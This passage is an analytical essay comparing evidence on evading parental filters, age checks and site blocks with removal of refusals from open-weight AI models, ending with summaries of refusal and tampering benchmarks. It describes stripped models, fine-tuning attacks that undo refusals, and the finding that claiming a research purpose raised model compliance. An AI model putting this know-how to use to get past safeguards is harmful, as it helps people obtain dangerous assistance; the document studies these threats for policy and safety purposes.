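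A teenager who watches a video on a friend's unfiltered phone has not circumvented a filter, and neither has a child who stumbles on something on a grandparent's unfiltered tablet. Switching from home wifi to mobile data to open a blocked page does count as circumvention. But anyone who can use a phone can do that, so it would not make a teenager one of the 9.6% who knew how to turn off a filter.

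Filters also miss some of what they should block. Mitchell and colleagues describe a test for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, in which filters on a moderate setting blocked 90% of pornography. The strictest setting blocked 91%, but it also blocked 24% of health information, up from 5% on the moderate setting. Modern filters may do better, but in the Heritage survey 48% of parents said theirs blocked obscene content rarely or only some of the time.

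A filter that blocks 90% of pornography can still have little effect on a survey that asks whether a child has seen any in the past year. If each page has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, independently of the others, a teenager who tries ten pages has a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of seeing at least one. The filter has removed nine-tenths of the pages, and the survey will usually record a failure. This works against filters especially when the user is motivated, because someone who is looking will keep trying. It involves no circumvention at all, since the filter simply let the page through. Przybylski and Nash's questions were broad as well, and their "images or video of someone naked" could include a film or a page of health advice that no filter was meant to block.

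The remaining explanation is that some parents install filters because their child has already seen pornography. If a mother finds pornography on her son's laptop in March and installs a filter in April, a survey in May will record a filtered home with an exposed child, even if the filter has worked perfectly since. This explanation, too, doesn't involve anyone getting past a filter. None of the household studies recorded whether the exposure or the filter came first. There are signs of this pattern in the American surveys, where young people whose parents had talked to them about online pornography, or checked their browsing history, were more likely to have come across it by accident. The timing may be less of a problem in the later British study, because some of those filters were on by default and parents didn't need a reason to install them.

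### The one randomised trial

Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which homes get a filter. Przybylski and Nash asked for such a trial in both of their papers. *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use* (Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2018) describes the closest equivalent, an experiment in Chile in 2013 and 2014. The government had given the children, who were in seventh and eighth grade, laptops and a year of internet access. The researchers sent weekly text messages to 7,707 parents for 14 weeks, and a randomly chosen half got messages offering help installing the laptop's parental controls.

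The offer had no detectable effect on how much the children used the internet, and their use did not change in the days after their families installed the software. Telling parents how much their child had downloaded that week reduced use by 6% to 10%.

Gallego and colleagues measured internet use in megabytes, so they could not tell whether the controls changed what the children saw. A child who swapped pornography for football highlights would have used about as much data as before. The trial also tested the effect of offering parental controls, and only about 15% of the parents who got the offer installed them with the researchers' help. Even if the software had cut internet use by a fifth in those homes, average use across all the homes offered it would have fallen by only 3%.

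Turning protections on by default may be more effective than offering them as an option. Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a mock social media platform in which 69% of children kept a setting that reduced sensitive content when it was already selected for them. The trial measured what children chose at sign-up, not what they later saw.

More than three quarters of the Chilean parents had said beforehand that their child used the internet too much or that they wanted more control over it. Most of them still didn't take up the offer, so most of their homes had no new barrier for a child to get past.

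## What people did when websites were blocked

A survey of filtered homes can rarely show whether the filter or the exposure came first. Laws are easier to study because they have start dates. In 2023 and 2024, Pornhub blocked access in one American state after another in response to state laws, so people in Utah lost access in a particular week while people in Colorado still had it. Economists could then measure how quickly people reacted and where they went instead.

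### Half a million devices

Brown and colleagues used browsing records from Comscore, a market-research company whose panel members install software that logs the websites they visit. The records cover about 550,000 computers and phones from January 2022 to December 2024. Fifteen states' laws took effect early enough in that period to study.

For each state where Pornhub was blocked, the economists compared the time people spent on adult sites in the 16 weeks before the block with the time they spent in the two months after it. They then subtracted the change over the same weeks in states where Pornhub was still available. If use fell by 40 seconds per device in Utah and by 5 seconds in the states without a block, they would attribute 35 seconds to the block. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed use equally across the country, such as a holiday. It works only if use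 in the two groups of states would have moved in parallel without the blocks, and before the blocks it very nearly did.

Comscore locates each device by its owner's registered details, not its IP address. A Texan who uses a VPN to appear to be in Canada therefore still counts as a Texan, which he would not in most other web traffic data.

| What happened to the time | Of 100 hours on the top 25 adult sites | Of the 50 hours on sites that complied |
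|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that never complied | 50 | |
| Continued on complying sites, attributed to VPNs | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to sites that never complied | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

Half of the viewing met no barrier because it took place on sites that ignored the law. The last column shows how people responded when they met one. Its unrounded figures are 59%, 21% and 21%.

The 60% is the least certain number in the table. Comscore doesn't record whether a device is using a VPN, so Brown and colleagues counted all the time left on complying sites as circumvention. This is reasonable for Pornhub, because nobody in the affected states could get in legally except in Louisiana, where it checked ages. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, and the remaining 46% probably continued through VPNs. That share dropped to 40% when the economists kept only the areas they could more confidently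 assign to a state.

The paper's totals imply that the other complying sites kept about 78% of their time and supply more than half of the time attributed to VPNs. Some of these sites let visitors in after an age check, so a visitor who proved his age would count as a circumventer. Pornhub accounts for 59% of time on complying sites by the economists' own figures, though they call this the "vast majority" and argue that the problem therefore hardly matters. They also checked some sites' compliance by visiting them in May 2026, well over a year after the data end, so a few may have had no barrier during the period studied.

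The estimate of how much viewing stopped is more reliable because it uses total time across all the sites. If only Pornhub had actually put up a barrier, the lost time would be 35% of the blocked time instead of 21%, but most of the viewing continued under either estimate.

These figures are shares of hours, and shares of people could look quite different. Among devices that visited adult sites, the third with the heaviest use account for about 95% of the time, so someone who looked at Pornhub twice a year and gave up at the first blocked page barely affects the result. The study is therefore mainly about motivated users, which makes it more useful here than a count of visitors.

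### How fast, and who

Time on Pornhub dropped when the block began and changed little after the first week. If many people had needed a month or two to find out about VPNs, it would have risen again. Presumably most of those who used a VPN already had one or could get one the same evening.

Other responses took longer. The increase in time spent on XVideos, the largest site that ignored the laws, grew from 0.20 minutes per device a week in the first month to 0.32 in the second. The fall in total time on adult sites also grew, from 0.21 minutes to 0.50, or 8% of the original total. Part of that growth is an artefact, because most of the blocks began on a Thursday or Friday and the "first week" was largely unblocked. But that wouldn't be enough to more than double the fall, so some people may have tried alternatives for a few weeks before losing interest. The study follows each state for only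 two months, which is too short to show whether they came back.

Brown and colleagues found no sign that people moved to obscure sites outside the top 25. Time spent on TikTok and Reddit, which both carry some adult material, seems to have risen, but by less than half of the drop in time spent on adult sites.

The panel contains only adults, so the economists looked for indirect evidence about teenagers and found two conflicting clues. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But desktop viewing fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which might mean that children on the family computer gave up more easily. Both differences are barely statistically significant, and with so many subgroups to compare, a few such results could arise by chance.

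The panel also underrepresents phones, which make up 13% of its devices, whereas about 92% of Pornhub's American visits come from mobile devices. Its software doesn't record activity in private browsing windows. However, people on both phones and other devices got round the blocks and switched sites, and total viewing didn't fall by more than 15% in any subgroup.

### Why search data can't measure amounts

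Two other studies of the same laws used Google Trends, which shows how interest in a search term changes over time. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared each affected state with a weighted average of unaffected states that had resembled it before the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were down 51%, searches for a large site that ignored the laws were up 48%, and searches for VPNs were up 24%.

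These figures don't show that nearly everyone who left one site went to the other, because Google Trends doesn't publish numbers of searches. It gives each term a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is that term's own peak in that place. If the first site began with 100 searches and the second with 40, for example, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain only 19.

Search counts are also a poor measure of viewing time. Someone may search for a VPN once and use it for a year, and a regular visitor may type a site's address without searching. Google locates searches by IP address, so when someone uses a VPN to appear to be in another state, their searches are counted there instead of in their own state.

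Search data cover a longer period. *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025) tracks weekly searches up to September 2025. Searches for "VPN" rose by about 47% in the week of a block, stayed high for around 20 weeks and then faded. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and showed no sign of fading.

The early spike in searches fits the quick response in the browsing data. The later decline is harder to interpret, because searches would fall whether people had started using a VPN or given up on the idea. Ford, who thinks the laws do more harm than good, suggests that motivated teenagers can easily get round them. He may be right, but his data can't test this because Google Trends doesn't show users' ages.

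### Britain after July 2025

Many British adults proved their age to get access, an option that most Americans facing a Pornhub block did not have. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) records more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. One person may have completed several checks, and the total includes checks on social media and dating sites.

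Others turned to VPNs, at least for a while. Daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 to about 1.5 million, according to The Independent (2025). ISPreview's *Ofcom Monitoring UK VPN Use Due to Circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025) quotes a letter from Ofcom's chief executive that puts the figure at around 1 million by the end of September. By November the figure was 900,000, so about 30% of the additional users remained after four months.

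These figures are modelled estimates that Ofcom buys from Apptopia, a firm that analyses app use. Ofcom disclosed the source in *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*, its reply to an information request. Daily figures also don't show whether a person deleted the app or now opens it only at weekends. Still, the pattern resembles Ford's curve, with a sharp rise in the first weeks and then a long decline to somewhat above the old level.

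The number of British visitors to Pornhub fell by 31% between July and August, and two other large sites lost 28% and 24% of theirs. Some of these people were still visiting the same sites through VPNs, which removed them from the British figures.

Ofcom also examined traffic at 17 sites that had never introduced age checks. Ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000, but traffic to unchecked sites as a group was broadly stable, which suggests there was no mass migration in the first six months. All ten of the most popular pornography sites in Britain now check ages. Since January 2026, however, the number of checked sites in the top 100 has fallen steadily as unchecked ones have become more popular. Ofcom has investigated 88 sites, and about three quarters have responded by adding checks or blocking British visitors.

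The best evidence on children comes from Ofcom's passive tracking of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a four-week period, 8% opened a pornography site. Half of those children, 4% of the whole panel, also reached sites without age checks, while the rest reached only sites that had them. Most visits (87%) lasted less than 30 seconds, which looks more like being stopped by a barrier than watching a video.

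Five of the children had visited pornography sites both before and after the rules changed. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8. But one 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub then tried 25 different sites. Another boy of the same age spent 25 minutes switching between Google and 15 sites before he stayed for a minute and a half on one without a check. This took patience but no technical skill. Five children are too few to establish a rate, but the boys behaved as one would expect motivated users to behave when some sites have a barrier and others don't.

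### Australia's ban on under-16s

On 10 December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on ten social media platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Children face no penalty, but platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep them out.

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 teenagers about four months later. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18, whom the law doesn't cover. Treating the older group as a guide to what the younger one would otherwise have done gives a compliance rate of

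1 − (63.8 ÷ 87.1) ≈ 27%.

Bursztyn and colleagues estimated it at 25% from a larger sample of about 2,000. Both figures are probably a little high, because social media use rises with age even without a ban.

Surveys that questioned families before and after the ban found smaller changes. Social media use fell from 86% to 81% after three months in a study of more than 4,000 families by the regulator eSafety, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* reports on a survey of 408 adolescents, in which daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose among 16-year-olds. Although the estimates differ, most of the children covered by the ban were still using the platforms.

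Like the Americans who already preferred XVideos, many of the children covered by Australia's social media ban had no block to get around. In Bursztyn and colleagues' first survey, 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds said that no platform had removed their account. Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds* reports that in the smaller before-and-after survey, most of the under-16s still on the platforms were using their own accounts.

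Teenagers who had to get around a restriction most often lied about their age. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 57% had given a false age when prompted, 44% had entered a false birthdate at sign-up, and 42% had used a parent's or older sibling's account. VPNs were the least common of the four methods, at 30%. Three quarters of the banned teenagers thought the restrictions were easy to get around.

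Friends' behaviour seems to have mattered more to teenagers than the difficulty of getting around a ban. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who believed that none of their five closest friends still used a banned platform, 15% used one, compared with 86% of those who believed all five did. Friends tend to be alike anyway, so this doesn't prove that they influenced each other. But when Bursztyn and colleagues asked the teenagers what share of their peers would have to leave before they would leave too, the average answer was 68%, and the same teenagers believed that only about 30% had left.

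From these answers, the economists correctly predicted that compliance would shrink. Their revised paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that only about 5% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying two months later. Weak enforcement could have produced the same decline, because a child whose friends go unpunished has little reason to stay away. A ban on a social product also has to overcome the pull of everyone still using it. Pornography lacks that pull, since a viewer loses nothing when other people stop watching, so compliance with bans on non-social products may fall more slowly than it did in Australia.

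### Free access that few people used

People who don't get around a website block may lack the means to do so, or they may not want the blocked content. It is hard to tell which from the American and British data. An experiment in Beijing could separate the two explanations because it gave people a free way around the block.

China's national filter blocks many foreign websites, including Google, Facebook and most well-known Western newspapers. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,807 university students at the end of 2015, 331 of whom already used a tool to get past the filter. The researchers gave a randomly chosen two thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to a good tool that took less than a minute to set up and normally cost $25 a month.

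Fifty-five percent of the students who got only the free subscription activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week, so ignored messages don't fully explain the lower rate. Students also already had a way around the blocks, since VPNs were on sale at prices they could afford.

Those who became regular users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news, though they could now reach the political reporting that the government most wanted to keep out. Chen and Yang couldn't see what students read on Twitter or searched for on Google, so they may have missed some political reading. But time on foreign sites didn't rise in weeks when there was more censored news.

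Some of the students with free access also received newsletters about foreign news. For two months these only described what was available, and reading didn't increase. For the next two months they included four quizzes that each paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Reading rose to 5.6 minutes a week among those who had activated the tool, and it stayed up after the payments ended. When the free subscriptions expired, about 23% of this group paid to renew. Fear of the government had probably not been the main obstacle, since $2.50 is a small reward for taking a serious risk. Many students seem to have underrated foreign news until they had a reason to try it.

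So interest can grow, and today's number of motivated users isn't a permanent limit. But telling people how to reach the material didn't increase their interest, which grew only after they had sampled it.

Chen and Yang also found that if a student read foreign news sites and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The roommate didn't need a VPN, because the student could pass on the information herself. In Chen and Yang's simulation, spread at this rate was too weak to inform the student population as a whole, even if many more students had free access. It would have been enough if every student had received both access and encouragement.

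The study measured spread only between roommates, so it probably missed some. Its findings about political news may also not apply to other blocked material. A student who has no interest in a censored protest won't ask her roommate about it, but half of the British children who had got past an age check had learned how from friends their own age. Stronger demand among the children could explain much of this difference.

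### Stronger barriers or wider ones

When lawmakers see people getting around a barrier, they usually want to strengthen it. Brown and colleagues discuss one proposal, in which a phone would confirm its owner's age at setup and pass the result to every adult site, even when the owner uses a VPN. They point out that people could still move to sites that ignore the system.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much each change might achieve. Suppose VPNs stopped working and people split the 30 hours now attributed to them evenly between moving to other sites and stopping, as they did with the other blocked time. People would then give up another 15 hours, for a total of 25 out of 100. VPN users are probably keener than the rest, though, and if they all moved to other sites, the total would stay at 10.

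Now suppose that VPNs kept working but every site complied. At the same 60% rate, people would continue 60 of the 100 hours through VPNs. The other 40 would stop if everyone who now switches sites gave up, and 20 would stop if those people got a VPN instead. Covering the remaining sites would therefore probably reduce viewing more than strengthening the barrier on sites already covered, but at least 60 of the original 100 hours would continue under either change.

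## What the filter evidence predicts for open models

Household filters, age checks and site blocks stop some motivated users, but most get past them, often with someone else's help. Anyone who expects the same to happen with refusals in open-weight models should be able to say what results would prove them wrong. To do that, they need to know which of the filter findings also apply to open models, and this depends on how refusals differ from filters.

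### Where the two barriers differ

A lack of skill limits the evasion of household filters much more than it limits the use of open-weight models stripped of their refusals. A girl who finds her parents' filter password unblocks only her own home, although she may give other children the idea of looking for their parents' passwords. When someone strips a model and posts the file, everyone who downloads it can use it without repeating the work. A clever teenager can also write a program that disables a filter and share it with classmates, but each of them still has to run it at home, on a computer that a parent may have set up.

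The parent may also notice that a child has got around the filter, as many parents in BMG Research's survey had. Nobody is watching a model that runs on the user's own computer, so its refusals can deter people only by being a nuisance. Someone with something to hide may choose a local model because nobody is watching.

A filter company that learns of a bypass can send its customers a fixed version, but a bypass that works on a downloaded model file today will still work on that file in ten years. People who want the best available tool will switch to newer models, and somebody will have to remove the refusals from those too. The old file, however, will still contain the same knowledge of chemistry as when it was released.

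Pornography that one website blocks is nearly always available on another. A model's help may be just as easy to replace if the user wants a rude poem or a fact from a textbook. Refusing such requests achieves little, and getting past the refusal does little harm. The problem is harder when the user couldn't get the help from a search engine, a library or a model with weaker refusals. The uplift is then large, so the refusal matters most, but a motivated user also has the most reason to remove it.

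Finally, people intent on serious harm are much rarer than curious teenagers. If one adult in a million wanted to cause mass casualties, the half a million devices in the American browsing study would on average include about half of one such person. The filter studies therefore measure how people with ordinary desires behave. They are weaker evidence of how someone planning an attack would learn to get around a restriction, since that person can't ask around as a teenager can at school. The children in BMG's survey who wanted adult content relied more than the others on videos and strangers' posts, and a would-be attacker would presumably depend even more on what strangers have made public.

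### Working it out and learning from others

Marketing researchers have a standard model of how a new product spreads, which also works for a trick. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (the odd title is a misprint), wanted to predict when people would make their first purchase of a new durable product. He assumed that some buyers decide for themselves and others follow people who have already bought. In the Bass model, the adoption rate among people yet to adopt is

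p + qF

where p is the rate at which people discover the thing on their own, q is the strength of learning from others, and F is the share of people who have already adopted. At the start F is zero, so only p counts. As F rises, the remaining people know more adopters, and qF takes over. Multiplying the rate by 1 − F, the share yet to adopt, gives the overall speed of growth. When q is larger than p, growth speeds up at first and then slows as the model runs out of new people.

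Bass tested the model on eleven products and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review, reports the same pattern for many products in many countries. These were all products that people bought, though, and the model can't be fitted to a product that nobody wants, because there is no sales curve.

Suppose q is 12 times p. The very first adopters are all self-taught. Once 10% of people have adopted, 1 ÷ (1 + 1.2), or about 45%, of the new adopters are self-taught, and by the time half have adopted, the figure is 14%. Averaging this fraction as F climbs from 0 to 1 gives the self-taught share when everyone has adopted:

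(p/q) ln(1 + q/p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. We can then work backwards from BMG's survey. The 21% of successful children who had worked out a method themselves imply a q/p of about 12. The 14% among those seeking adult content imply a value between 22 and 23. On this reading, once nearly everybody else knows the trick, a child who doesn't is 12 to 23 times as likely to pick it up from others in any given week as to work it out alone.

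These ratios are only illustrative, because fairly small changes in the assumptions change them a lot. BMG let children tick several sources, so some of the 21% also had help. If half of them did, the share who learned without help is about 10% and the ratio rises to about 34. Also, only 39% of children had got past a check. If all the rest could still do so, the self-taught are overrepresented among those who already have, and the ratio is about 32.

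Counting online videos as an outside influence would instead lower the ratio. Marketing researchers usually count advertising and other outside influences under p, and word of mouth under q. Of the successful children, 18% learned from videos. If we moved all of them to p, the share under p could be as high as 39%, and the ratio would fall to about 4. Learning from other people still outweighs the rest, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

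The equation also assumes that everyone in the population eventually adopts. Of the 58% of surveyed children who had heard of VPNs, fewer than half had used one, so hearing about a tool often isn't enough. The equation doesn't allow for a sudden change in the rules either. Of the children who had used a VPN, 29% had started 7 to 12 months before the survey, a period that includes the arrival of Britain's new legally required age checks, compared with 23% in the whole of the previous year. The checks had probably given them a new reason to want a VPN.

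We can't tell from the ratio of q to p how fast something spreads. For consumer products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38, a ratio of 13, and sales have peaked after about six years. If these were weekly rates, sales would peak after about six weeks, and the self-taught share would be the same.

People can pass on a finished stripped model as well as the method for making one, so the proportion who are self-taught should be lower for stripped models than the 14% to 21% found among children. This conclusion is more reliable than any of the ratios because it depends only on the direction of the difference.

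### The first break

If p were zero, the Bass model would predict that nobody ever adopts, because there would be no one to learn from. So somebody has to go first. If a share s of N people can defeat a barrier, and each person's ability is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of them can is

1 − (1 − s)^N

With s at 1 in 100,000 and N at 1 million, the chance that at least one person could get past the barrier is about 99.995%. On average, ten of the million could. If the barrier were a household filter and those ten kept quiet, they would unblock only ten homes, whereas one person who removed an open-weight model's refusals could supply everyone else with the modified model.

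| Share who can do it | Chance of at least one among 10,000 people | Chance of at least one among 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A barrier that would probably hold against 10,000 people is almost certain to fail against a million, so popular models should lose their refusals more reliably than obscure ones. Making a barrier 100 times harder to break can help a great deal, but an audience 100 times larger cancels the gain.

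Someone who can remove refusals may never do it or post the result. If each of the ten capable people had a 1% chance per day of doing both, the first copy would appear after about ten days on average. If only one of the ten would ever do both, with the same daily chance, the average wait would be 100 days.

The assumption that people's attempts are independent is more doubtful. People try methods they have read about, so a new safeguard that defeats every published method may defeat nearly everyone. A million people trying the same method are not much more likely to succeed than one person. The calculation works best for safeguards that known methods can defeat, and it can badly overstate the risk to a new kind of safeguard.

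### One break for everyone

In 2002, four Microsoft engineers argued that once one person breaks the copy protection on a work, everyone else can get a copy. Their paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues), used "darknet" for any means of sharing copied works, from cassettes passed between friends to Napster. It assumed that some users will always be able to get a widely sold work in a form they can copy, that people will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link these people to each other. It follows that a publisher can't rely on a lock that stops nearly everyone, because the few people it doesn't stop can supply the rest.

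They described protection as weak if a break on one device could be repeated on all others of the same kind, which the industry called "break once, break everywhere". Their main example was DVD encryption. The code for defeating it spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such tools.

The argument fits open-weight models well, since their developers invite people to copy them and refusals are the only barrier left to remove. It fits less well for what happens after the download. Someone who downloads a pirated film has everything they wanted, but instructions from a model with its refusals removed have no effect until someone acts on them, which may take materials, skill and nerve.

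Biddle and colleagues thought that some breaks in copy protection would not reach everybody. If users formed small, unconnected groups, even weak protection would work very well. They also cited measurements of Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central server, in which a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files because most people downloaded without sharing anything. Relying on so few computers makes such a network easier to attack than it looks. When the courts made Napster remove copyrighted songs from its index, users also left because the library was shrinking.

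File size also affected how much people copied. In 2002 music files were easy to download, but films were large enough that only very determined or very thrifty people downloaded them instead of renting one for a few dollars. The largest open-weight models may be in a similar position today, because few people own a machine that can run them. Biddle and colleagues hadn't measured how fast copies spread under any of these conditions, but said such measurements would be very useful.

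### The schoolboy who beat the government's filter

Five years later, the security writer Bruce Schneier applied the same reasoning to a household filter. The Australian government had begun giving families free filtering software, and Tom Wood, a 16-year-old in Melbourne, had quickly defeated it. In *Australian Porn Filter Cracked*, Schneier (2007) argued that the problem was that a clever child could write a program to let everyone else get round the filter, not that one child could get round it alone.

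The case is real, but some retellings get details wrong. The filter became available on Tuesday 21 August 2007, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. *Student cracks $84m porn filter* (Higginbottom and Packham, 2007) reported Wood's success four days later, on Saturday. Pyburne and Jolly (2014), in a history of internet filtering for the Australian Parliament, put the report on the day after the launch. Wood took roughly 30 minutes to beat the filter, but IDM's *Netalert a "Failure"* has him showing that it could be beaten 30 minutes after its release. Other teenagers may have beaten it earlier that week without telling a newspaper.

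Wood's method left the filter's icon on the screen, so a parent would have thought it was still running. The government responded by adding another filter, which he beat in 40 minutes. Being able to repair a barrier doesn't help much if the repair fails that quickly.

Helen Coonan, the minister responsible, at first called the hack an "unconfirmed report" and said the government had always known a filter would be a challenge to teenagers who were good with computers (iTnews, *Coonan says 'better to have filtering than not' after teen hack*). Two weeks later she said that Wood had bypassed the filter without compromising it. She explained that he had administrator privileges on the computer and had used software to override the password (Desmond, 2007, *NetAlert package effective, says Coonan*).

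This makes little difference to a parent looking at a false icon, but it makes the case more relevant to open-weight models. Coonan could advise parents to install the filter themselves and keep the administrator password. The developer of an open-weight model cannot give equivalent advice, because everyone who downloads the weights has full control of them.

Headlines about an "$84 million filter" are also misleading, because Pyburne and Jolly give A$84.8 million as the cost of a larger package. By mid-2008 the government had spent A$11.5 million on the filter scheme, including a website and a call centre, according to its written replies to a Senate committee, *Answers to Senate Estimates Questions on Notice* (2009).

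It is much less clear that the break mattered. The government had expected 2.5 million households to sign up, IDM reports, but people obtained only about 144,000 copies, and officials estimated that 29,000 were still in use, or about one for every 86 households expected. When a senator later asked how officials had arrived at their estimate, the written answer didn't explain. Even if the true number was several times higher, most Australian teenagers had no government filter to defeat, so Wood's method can't have changed what many of them saw. None of these accounts shows that anyone besides Wood used it.

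The Australian case is therefore good evidence that a first break can come within days, but not about uptake. It is also a single case that made the news because the filter was broken so quickly, and a filter that lasted three years would not have received the same coverage.

### Six predictions

Models stripped of their refusals were already in circulation when BMG carried out its survey, so these predictions were made with some knowledge of the outcome, but they are specific enough that evidence could prove them wrong.

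1. First breaks come fast. Somebody should publish a stripped copy of a popular open-weight model within days or weeks of its release. Models that few people want, or that few can run, should last longer. The prediction fails if popular models usually keep their refusals for months while people are trying to remove them. A safeguard that resists every known method would be the likeliest exception.

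2. Most users download a finished copy. About a fifth of the children who got past age checks had worked out how, and the share of people using stripped models who removed the refusals themselves should be smaller still. If it turned out to be larger, the comparison with filters would have failed at its strongest point. As on Gnutella, a few redistributors should also account for most of the downloads.

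3. Easier removal raises supply more than use, and easier downloading raises use. Suppose 1,000 people want a stripped version of some model and one person has posted a good one. If a new tool lets 50 others post their own, there are 51 copies and still about 1,000 interested people. Use might grow a little, because the extra copies would survive takedowns and cover less popular models. But a version that runs on an ordinary laptop, or that appears at the top of a search, could reach people who had wanted one and not managed to get it. The Beijing experiment suggests a limit to this, since students given free access to the whole internet mostly ignored the foreign news. The first half of the prediction fails if downloads rise in proportion to the number of copies, and the second half fails if making copies easier to find or run leaves use unchanged.

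4. Many users choose tools with no barrier. Half of the American viewing that Brown and colleagues measured was on sites that ignored the law, and 37% of British children had picked a service because it had no age check. People who want an AI model to do something questionable should likewise often use one that was never trained to refuse it, or an older tool that isn't an AI model at all. If nearly all recorded misuse involved stripped models, this prediction would be wrong. It should hold best for everyday requests and worst for expert help that only a few models can give.

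5. Friction deters a minority. Of the viewing time that ran into a barrier in America, about a fifth stopped. Of the British children who tried to get past an age check, about a quarter never managed it. One figure counts hours and the other children, so the agreement between them is partly luck, but both suggest that refusals should stop some motivated users and fail to stop most. The prediction would be wrong if most such people gave up when a model refused, or if almost none did. Warnings probably add little, since only 6% of the children who had got past a check thought that none of the risks BMG listed applied to them. How much a minority matters depends on the harm. A law that cuts pornography viewing by a tenth may disappoint its supporters, but a barrier that turned away one in five would-be poisoners would be worth having.

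6. Serious misuse follows motive and competence more than the number of copies. We can think of the number of serious attempts as the number of people who want to cause serious harm, multiplied by the share of them who can get a suitable model and the share who are competent enough to use its help. Once anyone determined can find a stripped model, another million downloads by curious people changes none of the three. This is the prediction with the least support from the filter studies, which contain hardly anyone with such motives. It also assumes that competence comes from the person. A model good enough to guide a beginner through every step would raise the share who are competent, and then access to it would matter a great deal. The prediction would fail if serious incidents rose in step with downloads, and the most worrying sign would be a beginner carrying out an attack that had previously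 taken an expert.

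## Tests of how well refusals hold in open models

How soon someone removes the refusals from a popular model depends partly on how hard that is to do. Researchers can measure the difficulty without waiting for a real attacker by tampering with a model themselves and counting how many harmful requests it answers before and after.

### Refusals left intact

Users don't need to remove a model's refusals if it already answers harmful requests. The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a pilot benchmark in July to find out how many models do. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was a single written question, plainly worded, with no second attempt after a refusal. The questions covered 26 of the 152 ways the organisation has listed that terrorists might misuse AI.

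The model refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, it warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway, so a tester who counted every warning as a refusal would have reported a refusal rate of 72%. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find.

Two of the 27 were stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received roughly the same number of questions, leaving those two out would raise the average refusal rate from 57% to about 61%.

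The testers also made requests with the same technical content but different stated purposes. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user said they wanted to cause harm, and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Some people who claim this are telling the truth, so a developer might defend some answers that the benchmark counts as failures. But the model can't check the claim, just as a website that asks visitors for their date of birth can't check their answers.

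Prediction 4 was that many people would use a tool with no barrier instead of defeating a barrier. Such tools exist for at least some requests. In the pilot, models complied with about two thirds of requests about avoiding detection and planning operations, so someone who wants that kind of help has little reason to look for a model stripped of its refusals. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so someone planning a bombing has more reason to look for one. This fits the expectation that the prediction would hold best for everyday requests and worst for expert help.

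Even for weapons, though, a motivated user needs only one model to answer. Nine of the 27, possibly including the two stripped ones, gave accurate and usable instructions at least once. If refusals were independent, a person who admitted a harmful purpose to five models would have a

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

chance of at least one answer. The true chance is probably lower, because models tend to refuse the same things. The pilot also can't show whether real people shop around like this, since its testers sent the questions themselves.

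The two safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's hosted Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, so open-weight models were not always less safe than hosted ones. Hosted models fail too. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office test of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test in October on more than 130 AI systems, and 60% failed, according to *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026). This test counted systems while the pilot counted responses, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether models have improved or worsened.

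### Tampering with 21 models

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and came from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and the French company Mistral. Other researchers had trained five of them, all versions of one Llama model, to resist tampering. Most of the nine methods retrained the model on harmful examples, but two used harmless material to see whether ordinary users might weaken refusals by accident.

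The researchers tried 40 settings for each of nine methods on every model, 360 attempts in all, and kept the most harmful result from each method. The benchmark therefore measures what a persistent attacker with a good computer could achieve, which is often more than a beginner would on a first attempt.

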